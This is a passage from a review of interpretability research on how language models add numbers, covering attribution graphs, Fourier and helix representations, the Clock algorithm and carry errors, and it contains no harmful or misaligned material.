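A feature that detects sums ending in 5 cannot work directly from the two operands. Before the threshold, its input is a sum of one part that depends on the first operand and one that depends on the second, or $f(a,b) = g(a) + h(b)$. It follows that

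$$f(1,4) + f(2,3) = f(1,3) + f(2,4)$$

because both sides equal $g(1) + g(2) + h(3) + h(4)$. If the feature fires for 1+4 and 2+3, both terms on the left are above the threshold. At least one term on the right must then be above it too, so the feature also fires for 1+3 or 2+4, which add up to 4 and 6. Ameisen and colleagues call this the parallelogram constraint.

A feature for a single combination, such as a first operand ending in 6 and a second ending in 9, doesn't have this problem. If each ending contributes 1 and the threshold is 1.5, the feature fires only when both are present. A later feature can then combine the features for all the combinations that give the same last digit.

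The researchers found this arrangement beyond 36+59 by examining the transcoder's fixed weights between features that were active on at least 10 of the 10,000 prompts. Features that promote numbers ending in 5 received input from both the feature for final digits 6 and 9 and the feature for 7 and 8. The circuit therefore seems to be a general method for two-digit sums.

### Suppressing one path at a time

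An attribution graph is a hypothesis about the original model, so Ameisen and colleagues tested it by intervening on Haiku. They set a group of features to the negative of their normal activations, then measured the effect on later features and the answer.

| Features suppressed | Effect |
|---|---|
| Operand ends in 6 | Last-digit path weakens, size path mostly intact, answer becomes 98 |
| Operand ends in 9 | Last-digit path weakens, size path mostly intact, answer becomes 91 |
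| Approximate size of either operand | Size path weakens, last-digit path intact |
| Lookup feature for 6 and 9 | Probability spreads over a range of about five numbers |
| Sum ends in 95 | Probability spreads over a wider range |

The researchers warn against reading much into the exact digits of the wrong answers. With the 6 suppressed, Haiku answered 98, which keeps the 9 from the correct answer and ends in the last digit of 9+9, as if a second 9 had replaced the 6. By the same logic, suppressing the 9 should give an answer ending in 2, the last digit of 6+6, but Haiku answered 91.

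The separation between the paths is better evidence than Nikankin and colleagues' ablations, where the neurons removed for comparison may have been inactive. Here both paths were active on the same sum, and suppressing either one left the other largely working. The result for the lookup feature also makes sense, because without the last digit Haiku has only an estimate of the answer's size. That estimate narrows the answer to about five numbers, which is more than precise enough for the method to work.

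Some of the agreement between the graph and the experiments is automatic, because the researchers held attention fixed and suppressing a feature is then almost certain to weaken the features it feeds directly. The informative results are the effects on features further downstream, and especially on the answer. The researchers also generally chose the range of layers where each intervention had the greatest effect, and they had to use negative activations because setting features to zero often changed too little. The experiments show that these features influence the answer in the expected direction, but not that they account for all of Haiku's addition.

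### The same feature in tables and citations

The lookup feature for 6 and 9 also fires in text without a plus sign. Lindsey and colleagues found it active in a table of astronomical measurements, where each row gives the start and end of a period. The earlier periods lasted 38 to 39 minutes and the current one began at minute 6, so Haiku predicted it would end at minute 45. In a table of business costs, the feature was active as the figures rose from $26,880 to $35,820, which in thousands is roughly 26 plus 9.

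The most surprising case is a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, in which Haiku has to predict the publication year. The journal's first volume appeared in 1960, so the year is 1959 plus the volume number, or 1995. The attribution graph for this prediction contained five features that also appeared in the graphs for simple sums. These acted in combination with features for journals founded around 1960 and for journals founded in years ending in 0.

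The researchers then replaced the lookup feature for 6 and 9 with the one for 9 and 9. Haiku's prediction changed from 1995 to 1998, which is consistent with 9+9 ending in 8. This is stronger evidence than the 98 in the earlier experiment, because the researchers chose a specific pair of digits and Haiku predicted the matching last digit. Suppressing the original feature had little direct effect on the prediction. It changed the answer mainly by weakening the features for the sum, which are the next step in the circuit.

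These examples are hard to explain as memorised answers to addition problems. They also show that the feature is more general than the prompt-specific heuristics one might expect a model to learn from written sums. No one yet knows how Haiku recognises that a citation calls for addition, or how it identifies which numbers to add.

Haiku can also use a sum as an intermediate result, as when it completes "assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==" with 27. In the attribution graph, the features for 4+5 promote 9 as an answer, but they also activate features that use the 9 in the multiplication. Other features, which respond to the type of expression, favour the multiplication. Lindsey and colleagues only suggest this explanation, based on one graph. It has less support than the citation case, where an intervention changed the answer as predicted.

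### "Carried the 1"

The researchers also asked Haiku to answer 36+59 in one word, and then asked how it got its answer. Haiku replied that it added the ones to make 15, carried the 1, and added the tens to make 9. But the graph for its answer of 95 in this conversation contained the same operand, lookup and sum features as before.

The explanation is partly right, because Haiku does seem to use the fact that 6 and 9 give a last digit of 5. But none of the features the researchers describe carries a 1 or adds the tens as a separate column, and the explanation leaves out Haiku's estimate of the size of the sum.

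Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to two separate kinds of learning. Haiku learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, which mostly describe the school method. It learned to add through whatever weight changes made its predictions more accurate, and nothing in training required its way of adding to match its explanations.

The example shows that a model can give a fluent, mathematically correct explanation that misdescribes how it reached its answer. But it involves only one question to one model, so it provides little evidence about whether models can report other facts about their internal states. "How did you get that?" is also ambiguous, since people often use it to ask for a justification. A person who estimated the answer might also describe the method taught in school.

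The graph is also incomplete, so a carrying mechanism could exist in the part the transcoder missed. The interventions show that the two paths matter, but they cannot rule out a third path.

Haiku gave its explanation after the answer, so the explanation could not have affected the answer. The example therefore does not show that written reasoning is useless. Testing whether models use the steps they write before an answer would require separate experiments.

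### Bag, graph or program

Ameisen and colleagues conclude that the models use "several intermediate heuristics rather than a coherent procedural program". One reason is that almost no feature represents the complete answer until the last few layers. Another is that the intermediate features also affect the answer directly. For example, the lookup feature for 6 and 9 activates the feature for sums ending in 5, but it also directly raises the logits of numbers ending in 5. In a conventional program, an intermediate step would affect the output only through the steps that follow it.

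But the circuit has more structure than an unordered bag. The lookup has to come before the features for the sum, as the parallelogram constraint shows, and Haiku reuses the lookup in citations and longer calculations. The researchers suggest replacing "bag of heuristics" with "graph of heuristics".

Taking the number with the right last digit that is closest to an estimate can reasonably be called an algorithm, even if it isn't the one taught in schools. It is a definite procedure, and it gives the correct sum whenever the estimate is less than 5 off. Haiku got all 10,000 sums right, so if it solved them all this way, its estimates were evidently close enough across that range.

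For two-digit sums, the circuit as a whole is closer to an algorithm than to a bag of heuristics, although "heuristic" fairly describes many individual features. The main reason for doubt is that the steps overlap. Haiku makes several estimates of different precision, and various other features also contribute to the answer. The perfect score also covers only two-digit sums, and a method that relies on estimating the whole sum to within 5 would need ever greater relative precision for longer numbers. An error of 5 is 5% of a sum near 100 but only 0.5% of a sum near 1,000.

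The transcoder may also affect how many heuristics there seem to be. Training penalises it for having many features active at once, which can split one general feature into several narrow ones. For example, Ameisen and colleagues looked for a feature that makes Haiku write "during", but found none that was active on all twelve prompts they tried that Haiku completed with that word. Larger transcoders also had more specialised features. Some of the special cases in Haiku's addition could therefore come from the method, which is a reason to look at a model's own neurons.

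### The same units in Llama's neurons

Outside researchers cannot repeat the experiments on Haiku, because Anthropic has not released its weights. *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) is free software that builds the same kind of graph for open models with up to 14 billion parameters. Its two worked examples use Gemma 2 2B and reproduce other findings about Haiku, but not the one about addition.

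In January 2026 Arora and colleagues looked for the addition features in the raw neurons of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They ran the same 10,000 sums, written as instructions, and computed each neuron's attribution. They then used AUROC to measure how well the attribution separated sums with a certain property, such as ending in 5, from the rest. AUROC is the chance that a random sum with the property gets a higher attribution than a random sum without it. A neuron unrelated to the property scores about 0.5. A neuron that separates the sums perfectly scores 1 if it contributes more when the property is present, or 0 if it contributes less.

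For each of the ten possible last digits, at least one neuron scored above 0.9. The best neuron for sums ending in 5 scored 0.995, and the best for sums ending in 1 scored 0.999. The neurons' plots show the same evenly spaced diagonals as Haiku's features for the last digit of the sum, so these features are not just a product of the transcoder. Nikankin and colleagues had already found similar neurons in Llama 3 8B.

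As a check, the researchers searched for neurons that track the sum's remainder after division by other numbers. For 3, 7 and 9, which have no special role in decimal notation, scores stayed between about 0.4 and 0.6. They found one neuron for odd and even sums, and one in the last layer for sums divisible by 5. If their criteria had been too loose, they should have found neurons for 3 and 7 as well.

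Neurons for the tens digit showed a less clear pattern. Arora and colleagues suggest that these neurons may respond to the approximate size of the sum, as Haiku's size features do. If so, Llama would have both of the results that Haiku combines, but the only evidence that the neurons affect Llama's sums is attribution. The researchers did not suppress one group of neurons to check whether the other still works.

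Transluce's automatic descriptions of these neurons may be accurate for ordinary text, but they miss what the neurons do when the model adds, so they would not have helped anyone find them. The description of a neuron that responds to sums ending in 7 mentions years and US presidents, and the description of one for a tens digit of 6 mentions Lyndon B. Johnson, who was president in the 1960s. *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) instead describes neurons by their role on the prompts under study. Its program records which input tokens drive each neuron and which output tokens the neuron promotes, groups neurons that are similar in both respects, and has language models write the descriptions. The program also replaces the manual grouping that Anthropic's researchers relied on, although a person still chooses the number of groups.

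The Llama study lists no lookup neurons, but its search would probably have missed them. The researchers listed only neurons with an AUROC of at least 0.8 or at most 0.2. An ideal neuron for 6 and 9 fires on 200 of the 1,000 sums that end in 5 and on no others. Its AUROC for "ends in 5" would be only 0.6, because it separates a fifth of those sums perfectly and does no better than chance on the rest. To find lookup neurons, the researchers would have to sort the prompts by the last digits of both operands instead of the last digit of the sum.

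Llama may also have less need for lookup-table features. The parallelogram constraint applies to units that add up their inputs and then apply a threshold. Each of Llama's neurons instead computes two such totals, passes one through a curve that keeps its sign, and multiplies it by the other. If the totals were $a+b-4$ and $6-a-b$, the product would be positive only when the sum is 5. Such a neuron could detect a particular sum in one step, so Llama could have the same sum features as Haiku without using the same lookup table to produce them.

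## Numbers on a helix: evidence for an algorithm

In Haiku, the features for a sum's size and for its last digit seem to belong to separate mechanisms. In February 2025, a month before Anthropic's papers, Kantamneni and Tegmark traced both kinds of information to a single representation. In their account, models represent each number as a point on a helix, a curve shaped like a spiral staircase, and add two numbers by combining their angles. They call this an algorithm, even in GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, where Nikankin and colleagues had reported a bag of heuristics.

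On all 10,000 sums of two whole numbers from 0 to 99, GPT-J got 80.5% right, Pythia-6.9B 77.2% and Llama 3.1 8B 98.0%. Most of the detailed work concerns GPT-J, whose MLP neurons are simpler than Llama's.

### Waves in the number tokens

The helix builds on earlier findings about waves in how models represent numbers. A Fourier transform rewrites a list of values as a sum of waves with different periods. One such list is the value of a single vector entry across the tokens for 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on. If the entry is high for even numbers and low for odd ones, it is a wave with a period of 2. An entry that depends only on the last digit repeats every ten numbers. Researchers call such waves Fourier features.

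In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned GPT-2 XL on sums such as "Put together 15 and 93", with numbers up to 260. The model got 99.7% of new sums right. The researchers read off its best guess after each layer and found that the guesses between layers 20 and 30 were mostly wrong but often within ten of the answer. Some parts of the model favoured all numbers near the answer, while others favoured all numbers that leave the same remainder as the answer when divided by a number such as 2. For 15+93, which is 108, the MLP in layer 33 favoured even numbers.

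The researchers then removed either the long waves or the short ones (periods of about 10 or less) from the outputs of attention, the MLPs or both.

| Waves removed from | Accuracy without long waves | Accuracy without short waves |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 99.1% | 78.4% |
| MLPs | 35.9% | 98.1% |
| Both | 5.9% | 27.1% |

Without long waves in the MLPs, the model tended to be wrong by 10, 50 or 100 but still got the last digit right. Without short waves in attention, its errors were smaller than 6. The long and short waves therefore serve the same functions as Haiku's size path and last-digit path. Attention and the MLPs also seem to compensate for each other on the last digit, because removing short waves from both lowered accuracy by 73 percentage points, while the losses from removing them separately add up to only 23.

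Models learn the waves from ordinary text. When Zhou and colleagues trained GPT-2 XL on the sums alone, starting from random weights, it developed no short waves. It reached 94.4% accuracy, and its errors were often off by one. GPT-2 small trained the same way reached only 54%, but it reached 100% in all five runs when they gave it the number vectors from a model trained on text.

But finding waves in a model doesn't show that the model uses them, so the case for an algorithm has to rest on interventions. *Convergent Evolution* found the same peaks at periods of 2, 5 and 10 in older word vectors and even in a plain count of how often each number occurs in text. An LSTM, an older kind of network, had a stronger period-10 wave than a comparable Transformer (the design behind most current language models), but a linear probe could not read the last digit from the LSTM's number vectors better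 than chance. The pattern is also not quite universal. *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* found it throughout six models from three families, but Kadlčík and colleagues found that OLMo 2 32B deviates from it.

### A circle for each digit

Levy and Geva tried one such intervention in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*. They first trained probes that place each decimal digit of a number on its own circle, with 0 to 9 spaced evenly around it. The probes recovered all the digits of a number 91% of the time in Llama 3 8B and 92% in Mistral 7B, which reads numbers one digit at a time. Probes for most other bases had accuracy below about 20%.

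The researchers then gave Llama prompts such as "375+0=" and rotated one digit's circle by half a turn in an early layer. If the model uses the circles, rotating the one for the tens digit should change its answer from 375 to 325. The model gave the exact intended number in 10 to 15% of cases, and about half of its answers were close to it. Replacing the number with a random one would produce the intended answer 0.1% of the time. The circles affect the answer, but the model must also have other information about the number that the intervention left unchanged.

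Levy and Geva thought digit circles would explain why errors often affect a single digit. When Llama added seven numbers, most of its wrong answers were off by an exact multiple of 10 or 100. In comparisons, it was right 94% of the time when two numbers differed only in the units digit and 92% when they differed only in the hundreds digit. Closeness in value therefore made little difference here, unlike in the comparisons across notations and units.

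### The helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark looked at GPT-J's activations after the first layer. They found waves with periods of 2, 5 and 10, and also a direction along which the activations moved almost in a straight line from 0 to 99. A model needs something like this line because circles repeat, so they cannot tell it which of two numbers is larger. The researchers combined the line and the circles in one formula for the activations of a number $a$:

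$$h_a = C\,B(a)^{\top}$$

$$B(a) = \left[a,\ \cos\frac{2\pi a}{2},\ \sin\frac{2\pi a}{2},\ \ldots,\ \cos\frac{2\pi a}{100},\ \sin\frac{2\pi a}{100}\right]$$

$B(a)$ contains $a$ and a cosine and a sine for each of the periods 2, 5, 10 and 100. The researchers fitted the matrix $C$ to the activations, and it maps these nine values to GPT-J's 4,096 dimensions. An ordinary helix combines a line with one circle, but this one combines a line with four. The researchers used some judgement in choosing the periods. The period-2 wave stood out when they analysed 360 numbers but not when they analysed 361, and they chose 100 partly because people write numbers in base 10.

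The period-100 circle turns by 3.6° with every step, while a circle for the tens digit jumps only when that digit changes, as from 39 to 40. It would be hard to tell the two apart with probes like Levy and Geva's. When the circles are best aligned, each number on the smooth one lies within 16.2° of the mark for its tens digit, and a probe that picks the nearest mark errs only beyond 18°. Kantamneni and Tegmark have some evidence for the smooth version. They fitted a period-100 helix without any numbers ending in 3, and 93 then fell correctly between 89 and 95.

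To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, researchers gave the model a sum with the wrong first operand and replaced the activations at that operand with the helix's approximation of those for the right one. The table shows how much this raised the logit of the right answer at the best layer, compared with patching in the real activations or either of two other nine-part descriptions. One is principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the directions in which the activations vary most, and the other is a polynomial, which uses powers of $a$.

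| Task | Real activations | Helix | PCA | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a+b$ | 8.34 | 7.21 | 6.13 | 3.09 |
| $a-23$ | 7.45 | 7.05 | 6.16 | 2.93 |
| $a$ divided by 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 4.55 | 5.24 | 4.55 |
| $a \times 1.5$ | 7.86 | 5.16 | 6.65 | 4.84 |
| Remainder of $a$ after division by 2 | 0.98 | 1.11 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| Solve $x-a=0$ | 6.70 | 4.56 | 4.77 | 2.98 |

For addition, the helix recovered 86% of the effect of the real activations, and PCA recovered 73%. A helix fitted to four fifths of the numbers also worked on the rest, but one fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no effect. The formula therefore doesn't work just because it is flexible enough to fit any data. Removing the helix's dimensions hurt addition about as much as removing the operand's activations altogether.

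On three of the six tasks, however, the helix did worse than PCA, which makes no assumptions about numbers. One of them was solving $x-a=0$, where the model only has to repeat $a$. The helix therefore leaves out some of the useful information about a number in GPT-J's activations.

### Adding angles

The proposed method is called the Clock algorithm, after earlier work on small networks trained on modular addition. On a clock face, five hours after nine is two, because the angles for nine and five add up to more than a full turn. Under this proposal, GPT-J does this on four circles at once. The angles for 36+59 are as follows.

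| Period | Angle per unit | 36 | 59 | Sum | What the sum means |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 180° | 0° | 180° | 180° | Odd |
| 5 | 72° | 72° | 288° | 0° | Divisible by 5 |
| 10 | 36° | 216° | 324° | 180° | Ends in 5 |
| 100 | 3.6° | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | 95 or 195 |

This method has no carry step. The angles on the period-100 circle already include the units digits, so the 9 in 95 comes out right.

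The period-100 circle could give the answer almost by itself, but only if it were very precise, since an error of 2° would turn 95 into a neighbouring number. The period-10 circle can be off by almost 18° and still give the right last digit. Once the last digit is known, the candidates are ten apart, so the period-100 circle can also be off by almost 18°, or 5 units, which is the same margin as in Haiku's circuit.

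Kantamneni and Tegmark think this tolerance is why models use circles at all. They fitted a straight line to GPT-J's number representations and added numbers by adding their positions on the line. The line fitted very well ($R^2$ of 0.997), but for sums below 100 this method gave the right answer less than 20% of the time, while GPT-J itself was right more than 80% of the time.

The hard part for a network is adding the angles, because it stores each angle as a cosine and a sine. It could use the identity

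$$\cos(x+y) = \cos x \cos y - \sin x \sin y$$

On the period-10 circle, $x$ is 216° and $y$ is 324°. The first product is −0.65 and the second is 0.35, and subtracting the second from the first gives −1, the cosine of 180°. This calculation requires multiplying information about one operand by information about the other, and the researchers could not find where GPT-J does so. They showed that GPT-J starts with helices for the operands and produces a helix for the sum, but the trigonometry in their title is a hypothesis about how it gets from one to the other.

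### Errors of exactly ten

The algorithm also makes a prediction about mistakes. Suppose the model scores each candidate $n$ by how well it matches the sum on each circle, and gives the circles equal weight:

$$S(n) = \sum_{T} \cos\left(\frac{2\pi(n-95)}{T}\right), \qquad T = 2, 5, 10, 100$$

| Candidate | Period 2 | Period 5 | Period 10 | Period 100 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
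| 85 or 105 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.81 | 3.81 |
| 93 or 97 | 1 | −0.81 | 0.31 | 0.99 | 1.49 |
| 94 or 96 | −1 | 0.31 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 1.12 |
| 90 or 100 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 0.95 | −0.05 |
| 195 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |

The most likely wrong answers are exactly ten away from the correct one, and an answer that is off by one is much less likely. The shorter waves give 195 and 95 the same score, so the model needs the helix's linear component or a longer wave to distinguish them. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that GPT-J's neurons often promote answers in waves with a period of 200, which would separate the two.

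GPT-J's mistakes fit the helix account well. Of its wrong answers that were numbers, 45.7% were ten too low and 27.9% were ten too high. Zhou and colleagues had found a similar pattern when the prompt included solved examples. In their tests, 93% of GPT-J's errors were off by a multiple of ten, compared with 73% for Phi-2, 87% for PaLM 2, and 100% for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

The equal-weight score is symmetric, so it doesn't explain why answers are more often too low than too high. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that GPT-J's logits usually slope downwards as the candidate answers get larger. This small preference for low numbers would favour 85 over 105, and it could also explain why GPT-J makes more mistakes when the operands are large. But the logits directly determine the answer, so the slope mostly describes the same bias without explaining its cause.

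A dropped carry would also make an answer ten too low. If that were the main cause, these errors should be concentrated on sums whose units digits add up to 10 or more. The researchers found no significant concentration there. This is strong evidence against dropped carries as the main cause, because GPT-J made several hundred such errors, enough to show a large effect.

Errors of ten are much weaker evidence for the Clock algorithm itself. A bag of heuristics with reliable rules for the last digit and imprecise rules for size would make the same mistakes, and so would Haiku's circuit with a poor estimate. Near misses would be more informative, because equally weighted circles make 93 and 97 more likely errors than 94 and 96, which have the wrong parity, whereas rules for approximate size should make the closer numbers more likely. The weights in a real model may not be equal, so researchers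 would have to estimate them from its activations before making the comparison.

### The parts of GPT-J that add

Kantamneni and Tegmark next worked out which parts of GPT-J handle the helices. Patching just 20 of its 448 attention heads achieved 84% of the effect of patching them all. Eleven of these 20, mostly in layers 9 to 14, bring the operands' helices to the last position. Five later heads write the helix for the sum to the output, and the other four do some of both.

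The MLPs matter more, and 11 of the 28 account for 95% of their combined effect. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 mostly read the operands' helices and produce one for the sum. Those from layer 19 onwards mostly read the sum's helix and raise the logits of matching answers. At some layers, the nine-part helix for the sum described the last position better than 27-dimensional PCA.

Finally, the researchers looked at the 4,587 most important neurons, about 1% of the total. With all other neurons held at their averages, GPT-J still solved 80% of the prompts. They fitted each neuron's input, before its activation function, with the formula

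$$N(a,b) = \sum_{t} c_t\, t + \sum_{t}\sum_{T} c_{T,t} \cos\left(\frac{2\pi}{T}(t - d_{T,t})\right)$$

where $t$ is $a$, $b$ or $a+b$, and $T$ is one of the four periods. When they put these fitted values into the model instead of the real ones, it kept about 75% of its performance.

This is a good result for a formula with only 27 adjustable numbers per neuron. But because the formula includes $a+b$, it can describe a neuron that responds to the sum without explaining how the model computes the sum. The researchers also didn't compare the formula with an equally flexible description built from ranges and remainders, which might have fit just as well.

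Llama 3.1 8B is the best of the three models at addition, but the evidence that it uses the algorithm is the weakest. Its operands fit the helix well, but the helix for the sum had less effect on the answer than in the other two models. The researchers suspect this is because Llama's neurons multiply two totals, which may allow other methods of addition. In their blog post, they say models probably combine several algorithms.

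### August plus six

Feucht and colleagues studied how Llama adds by asking it questions such as "What month is six months after August?" Llama seems to treat August as 8, add 6 to get 14, and convert 14 to February, even though it represents months on a circle and could rotate that circle by half a turn.

The best evidence comes from patching between the two kinds of problem. Copying the activations that encode the sum from "6+8=" into a question about months made Llama answer February. After such patches, Llama gave the month matching the copied sum about as often as it normally gets questions about months right. Copying activations from a month question into an addition problem made it answer 14. When Llama had got the month question wrong, patching in this direction still produced the correct sum 63% of the time, so the mistake must have come later, when Llama converted the number to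 a month.

The patched answer was sometimes 114 instead of 14. This is the tie from the table above, since numbers 100 apart have the same position on all four circles. Feucht and colleagues suggest that Llama may not represent the hundreds when it adds months, because those sums are always small.

Much of the addition happens in 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2% of that layer's MLP. Switching them off lowered accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%. Switching off all the layer's other neurons lowered it to 86%, mostly through errors on large operands. The 28 neurons form separate groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. Each neuron adds a vector to the circle with its group's period, and the vectors from each group sum to a vector that points towards the answer.

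These neurons are also a possible mechanism for the multiplication that was missing in GPT-J. In questions about months, weekdays and hours, 17 of the 28 neurons compute two totals, one mainly from the first operand and one mainly from the second, and multiply them. For example, one neuron's first total is high when the starting hour is a multiple of 5, and its second is high when the number of hours to add leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 5. In ordinary addition, though, both totals in every neuron depend on both operands, and the researchers did not show that the products follow the trigonometric identity.

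Setting the circles to a different sum also changed Llama's answers, but only when the circles were enlarged to ten times their natural size. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, a summary of the same work, calls the story "compelling, but incomplete" for this reason.

### Rules or waves

The helix and bag-of-heuristics accounts conflict less than they seem to, because the same neuron can fit both. For example, a neuron's input might be a wave with a period of 10 that peaks at sums ending in 5. The wave is 1 at its peak and 0.81 for sums ending in 4 or 6, so a neuron that fires only above 0.9 fires exactly when the sum ends in 5. Nikankin and colleagues would label this a heuristic. Similarly, if the wave has a period of 100 and peaks at 92, a neuron with a threshold of 0.96 fires for sums from 88 to 96.

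Naganna and colleagues note that waves could also explain why one neuron often fits several heuristics. A neuron that combines waves with periods of 2 and 10 might fit both a rule for even results and a rule for results ending in 8.

Ameisen and colleagues take a similar view of Haiku, describing its features as essentially high- and low-precision versions of the Clock method. They say that some look like the neurons that Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted with waves. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Anthropic researchers Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) report another case, from a task where Haiku has to decide when to break a line of text. Haiku uses positions along a curve to represent how many characters the line has so far, and families of features divide the curve into sections, so a list of the features and a description of the curve would be two accounts of the same thing.

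Some units, however, do not fit the waves. Haiku has features for numbers that start with 9 or with 95, which Ameisen and colleagues say Fourier terms cannot describe. Numbers that start with 9 include 9, 90 to 99 and 900 to 999, and these don't recur at regular intervals. A wave with a period of 100 also doesn't fit the Llama neuron for sums from 240 to 270, because the wave would peak again near 155 and 355. Describing that neuron would require a longer wave or the linear part of the helix. Waves therefore describe the last digit very well but the size of a number only in part.

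Researchers still disagree about whether the neurons apply separate rules or jointly carry out one operation, adding angles, as the Clock account holds. The 28 neurons in Llama give that account some support because their vectors add up to the correct angle. But contributions from separate rules for the last digit could add up in the same way.

An experiment with half steps could distinguish the two accounts. In 36+59, researchers could turn all the circles of the first operand forward by half a unit and all those of the second back by half a unit, just before the model combines them, so that it adds 36.5 and 58.5. If the model adds angles, the two changes cancel and 95 should keep its full lead. If it has rules for particular pairs of digits, none fits 6.5 and 8.5. The rules for 6 and 9 and for 7 and 8 might partly fire and favour a last digit of 5, but the rule for 6 and 8 would favour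 4 and the rule for 7 and 9 would favour 6, so 95's lead should shrink. Turning the circles by a whole unit instead, which gives 37+58, would be a good control because both accounts predict no loss.

Questions about months may be the best place to try turning one operand in Llama without disturbing the other. Just before the MLP in layer 18, Feucht and colleagues could replace either the month or the number of months to add and get the predicted answer more than 95% of the time. Turning one operand alone would be harder in ordinary addition, because Llama has already partly mixed the operands by that point.

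## Why carries go wrong in long sums

Most of the evidence so far comes from sums whose answers fit in one or two tokens. In longer answers, a carry that starts in the last column can change the first digit, which the model has to write before any of the others.

### A first digit that depends on the last column

The sum 278+721 is 999, while 278+722 is 1000, so a model that writes one digit at a time has to begin with 9 for the first sum and 1 for the second. In both sums, the hundreds digits add up to 9, and so do the tens digits. Only the units totals differ, at 9 and 10. In the second sum, the carry from the units raises the tens total to 10, and the carry from the tens then raises the hundreds total to 10.

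When two numbers are added, the carry into any column is at most 1. A column whose digits add up to 8 or less therefore never carries, and one whose digits add up to 10 or more always does. If the digits add up to 9, the column carries exactly when the column to its right does. Two random digits add up to 9 in 10% of cases, so a model that uses only the next column to the right can determine the carry in the other 90%.

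This method is more likely to fail on longer numbers. A random 20-digit sum has, on average, about two places where one column isn't enough to determine the carry, and about one sum in seven has none. A model that guessed at each of these places and made no other mistakes would get about 38% of 20-digit sums right.

### Looking one column ahead

In *The Lookahead Limitation*, Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025) propose that language models add roughly by estimating each carry from the digits one column to the right. The model adds those digits and works out the smallest and largest carry they could produce. If the two differ, it picks one at random. For 147+293, the tens digits add up to 13, so the carry must be 1 and the model correctly gives 4 as the first digit. For 147+255, they add up to 9, so the carry could be 0 or 1 and the model picks 3 or 4 at random, although the correct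 answer is 402.

The researchers tested Gemma-7B and Mistral-7B, which write one digit per token, and Llama 3 8B, which writes up to three. They first trained probes on the activations from which each model predicts the hundreds digit of a three-digit answer. In Gemma and Mistral, the probes identified the answer's tens digit much better than its units digit, where accuracy stayed below 24% at every layer (chance is about 10%). This fits the rule, but a model only needs to know whether the units column carries, and a probe for the units digit could miss that.

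A more direct test used five sets of 100 sums, and each set had a different pattern of carries. The table shows how often the models got the hundreds digit right.

| Kind of sum | Example | Tens digits settle the carry? | Gemma | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No carries | 231+124 | Yes | 100% | 100% |
| Only the units carry | 236+125 | Yes | 99% | 100% |
| The tens digits carry by themselves | 252+163 | Yes | 99% | 100% |
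| Tens digits total 9, units carry | 246+155 | No | 81% | 77% |
| Tens digits total 9, no carry | 256+142 | No | 86% | 71% |

Nearly all the errors occur where the rule predicts. But the rule predicts 50% accuracy in the last two rows, and both models did much better. A general preference for carrying, or for not carrying, can't explain this, because it would raise accuracy in one row and lower it in the other. The models must therefore have had some information about the units column when they wrote the hundreds digit.

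Llama, which has to produce all three digits at once, got 100% in both of those rows. To find its limit, Baeumel and colleagues gave it six-digit sums such as 111,382+111,634, which is 223,016. The first token, 223, depends on a carry that starts in the tens column and passes through the hundreds. On such sums, Llama's accuracy on the last digit of the first token dropped sharply. Llama can evidently follow a carry through several columns within one token, so a general inability to carry doesn't explain its failures across tokens. It may not work out the later columns well enough before it has to write the first token.

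### Adding more than two numbers

Carries are harder to predict when more numbers are added. With four numbers, the carry into a column can be as high as 3, so if the column's digits add up to a number ending in 7, 8 or 9, the carry into the next column depends on the carry coming in.

Baeumel and colleagues calculated the rule's expected accuracy by counting possible column totals. Two digits can have 19 different totals. The rule is always right for 18 of them and right half the time for the other, which is 9, so its expected accuracy is (18 + 0.5)/19, or 97.4%. This treats all totals as equally common, although random digits add up to 9 ten times as often as they add up to 0. Weighted by how often each total occurs, the rule's accuracy is 95% for two numbers and falls by five points for each additional number, up to ten numbers.

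The table compares both predictions with the models' results on three-digit numbers, with one solved example in the prompt.

| Numbers added | Rule as published | Rule with random digits | Gemma, first digit | Mistral, first digit | Gemma, whole answer | Mistral, whole answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 97.4% | 95% | 98.0% | 97.5% | 98.0% | 96.5% |
| 3 | 92.8% | 90% | 96.5% | 93.8% | 79.0% | 73.9% |
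| 4 | 87.8% | 85% | 90.7% | 81.4% | 54.5% | 43.7% |
| 5 | 82.6% | 80% | 83.9% | 70.8% | 24.5% | 15.5% |

Gemma did better than the rule in all four rows, so the rule is not a true upper limit on the models' accuracy, although the researchers consider it one and say that it predicts the models' decline precisely. Random guessing is also a poor strategy with four numbers, because the units column carries at least 1 in 93% of cases. A model that looked only one column ahead but always chose the more likely carry would get about 95% of first digits right, so the rough match with the published curve is weaker evidence than it looks.

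The models must also have made mistakes that the rule doesn't explain, perhaps in adding the four digits of a single column. When a model adds four three-digit numbers, only the thousands and hundreds digits can depend on columns that the rule ignores. Guessing at those two digits would still leave about 72% of answers entirely right, but Gemma got only 55% right and Mistral 44%.

### Carries and the digit circuits

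In their digit-by-digit study, Baeumel and colleagues tested whether the neuron groups they had found in Llama 3 8B for units, tens and hundreds also handle carries. They ran 347+231, which is 578, and replaced the units group's activations with those from 347+415, where 7+5 carries. The answer should become 582 if these neurons also pass on the carry, or 572 if they only determine the units digit.

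Across 200 pairs of this kind, answers like 572 gained much more probability than answers like 582. Similarly, copying the tens group's activations from 347+482, which carries from the tens to the hundreds, mostly changed only the tens digit. The researchers concluded that separate mechanisms probably handle the carries.

This result is less surprising given how they chose the neurons. They identified all three groups using sums without carries, so they had no reason to include a neuron that responds only to carries. The experiment shows that a model can represent a column's digit separately from its carry, but it doesn't show where the model represents the carry.

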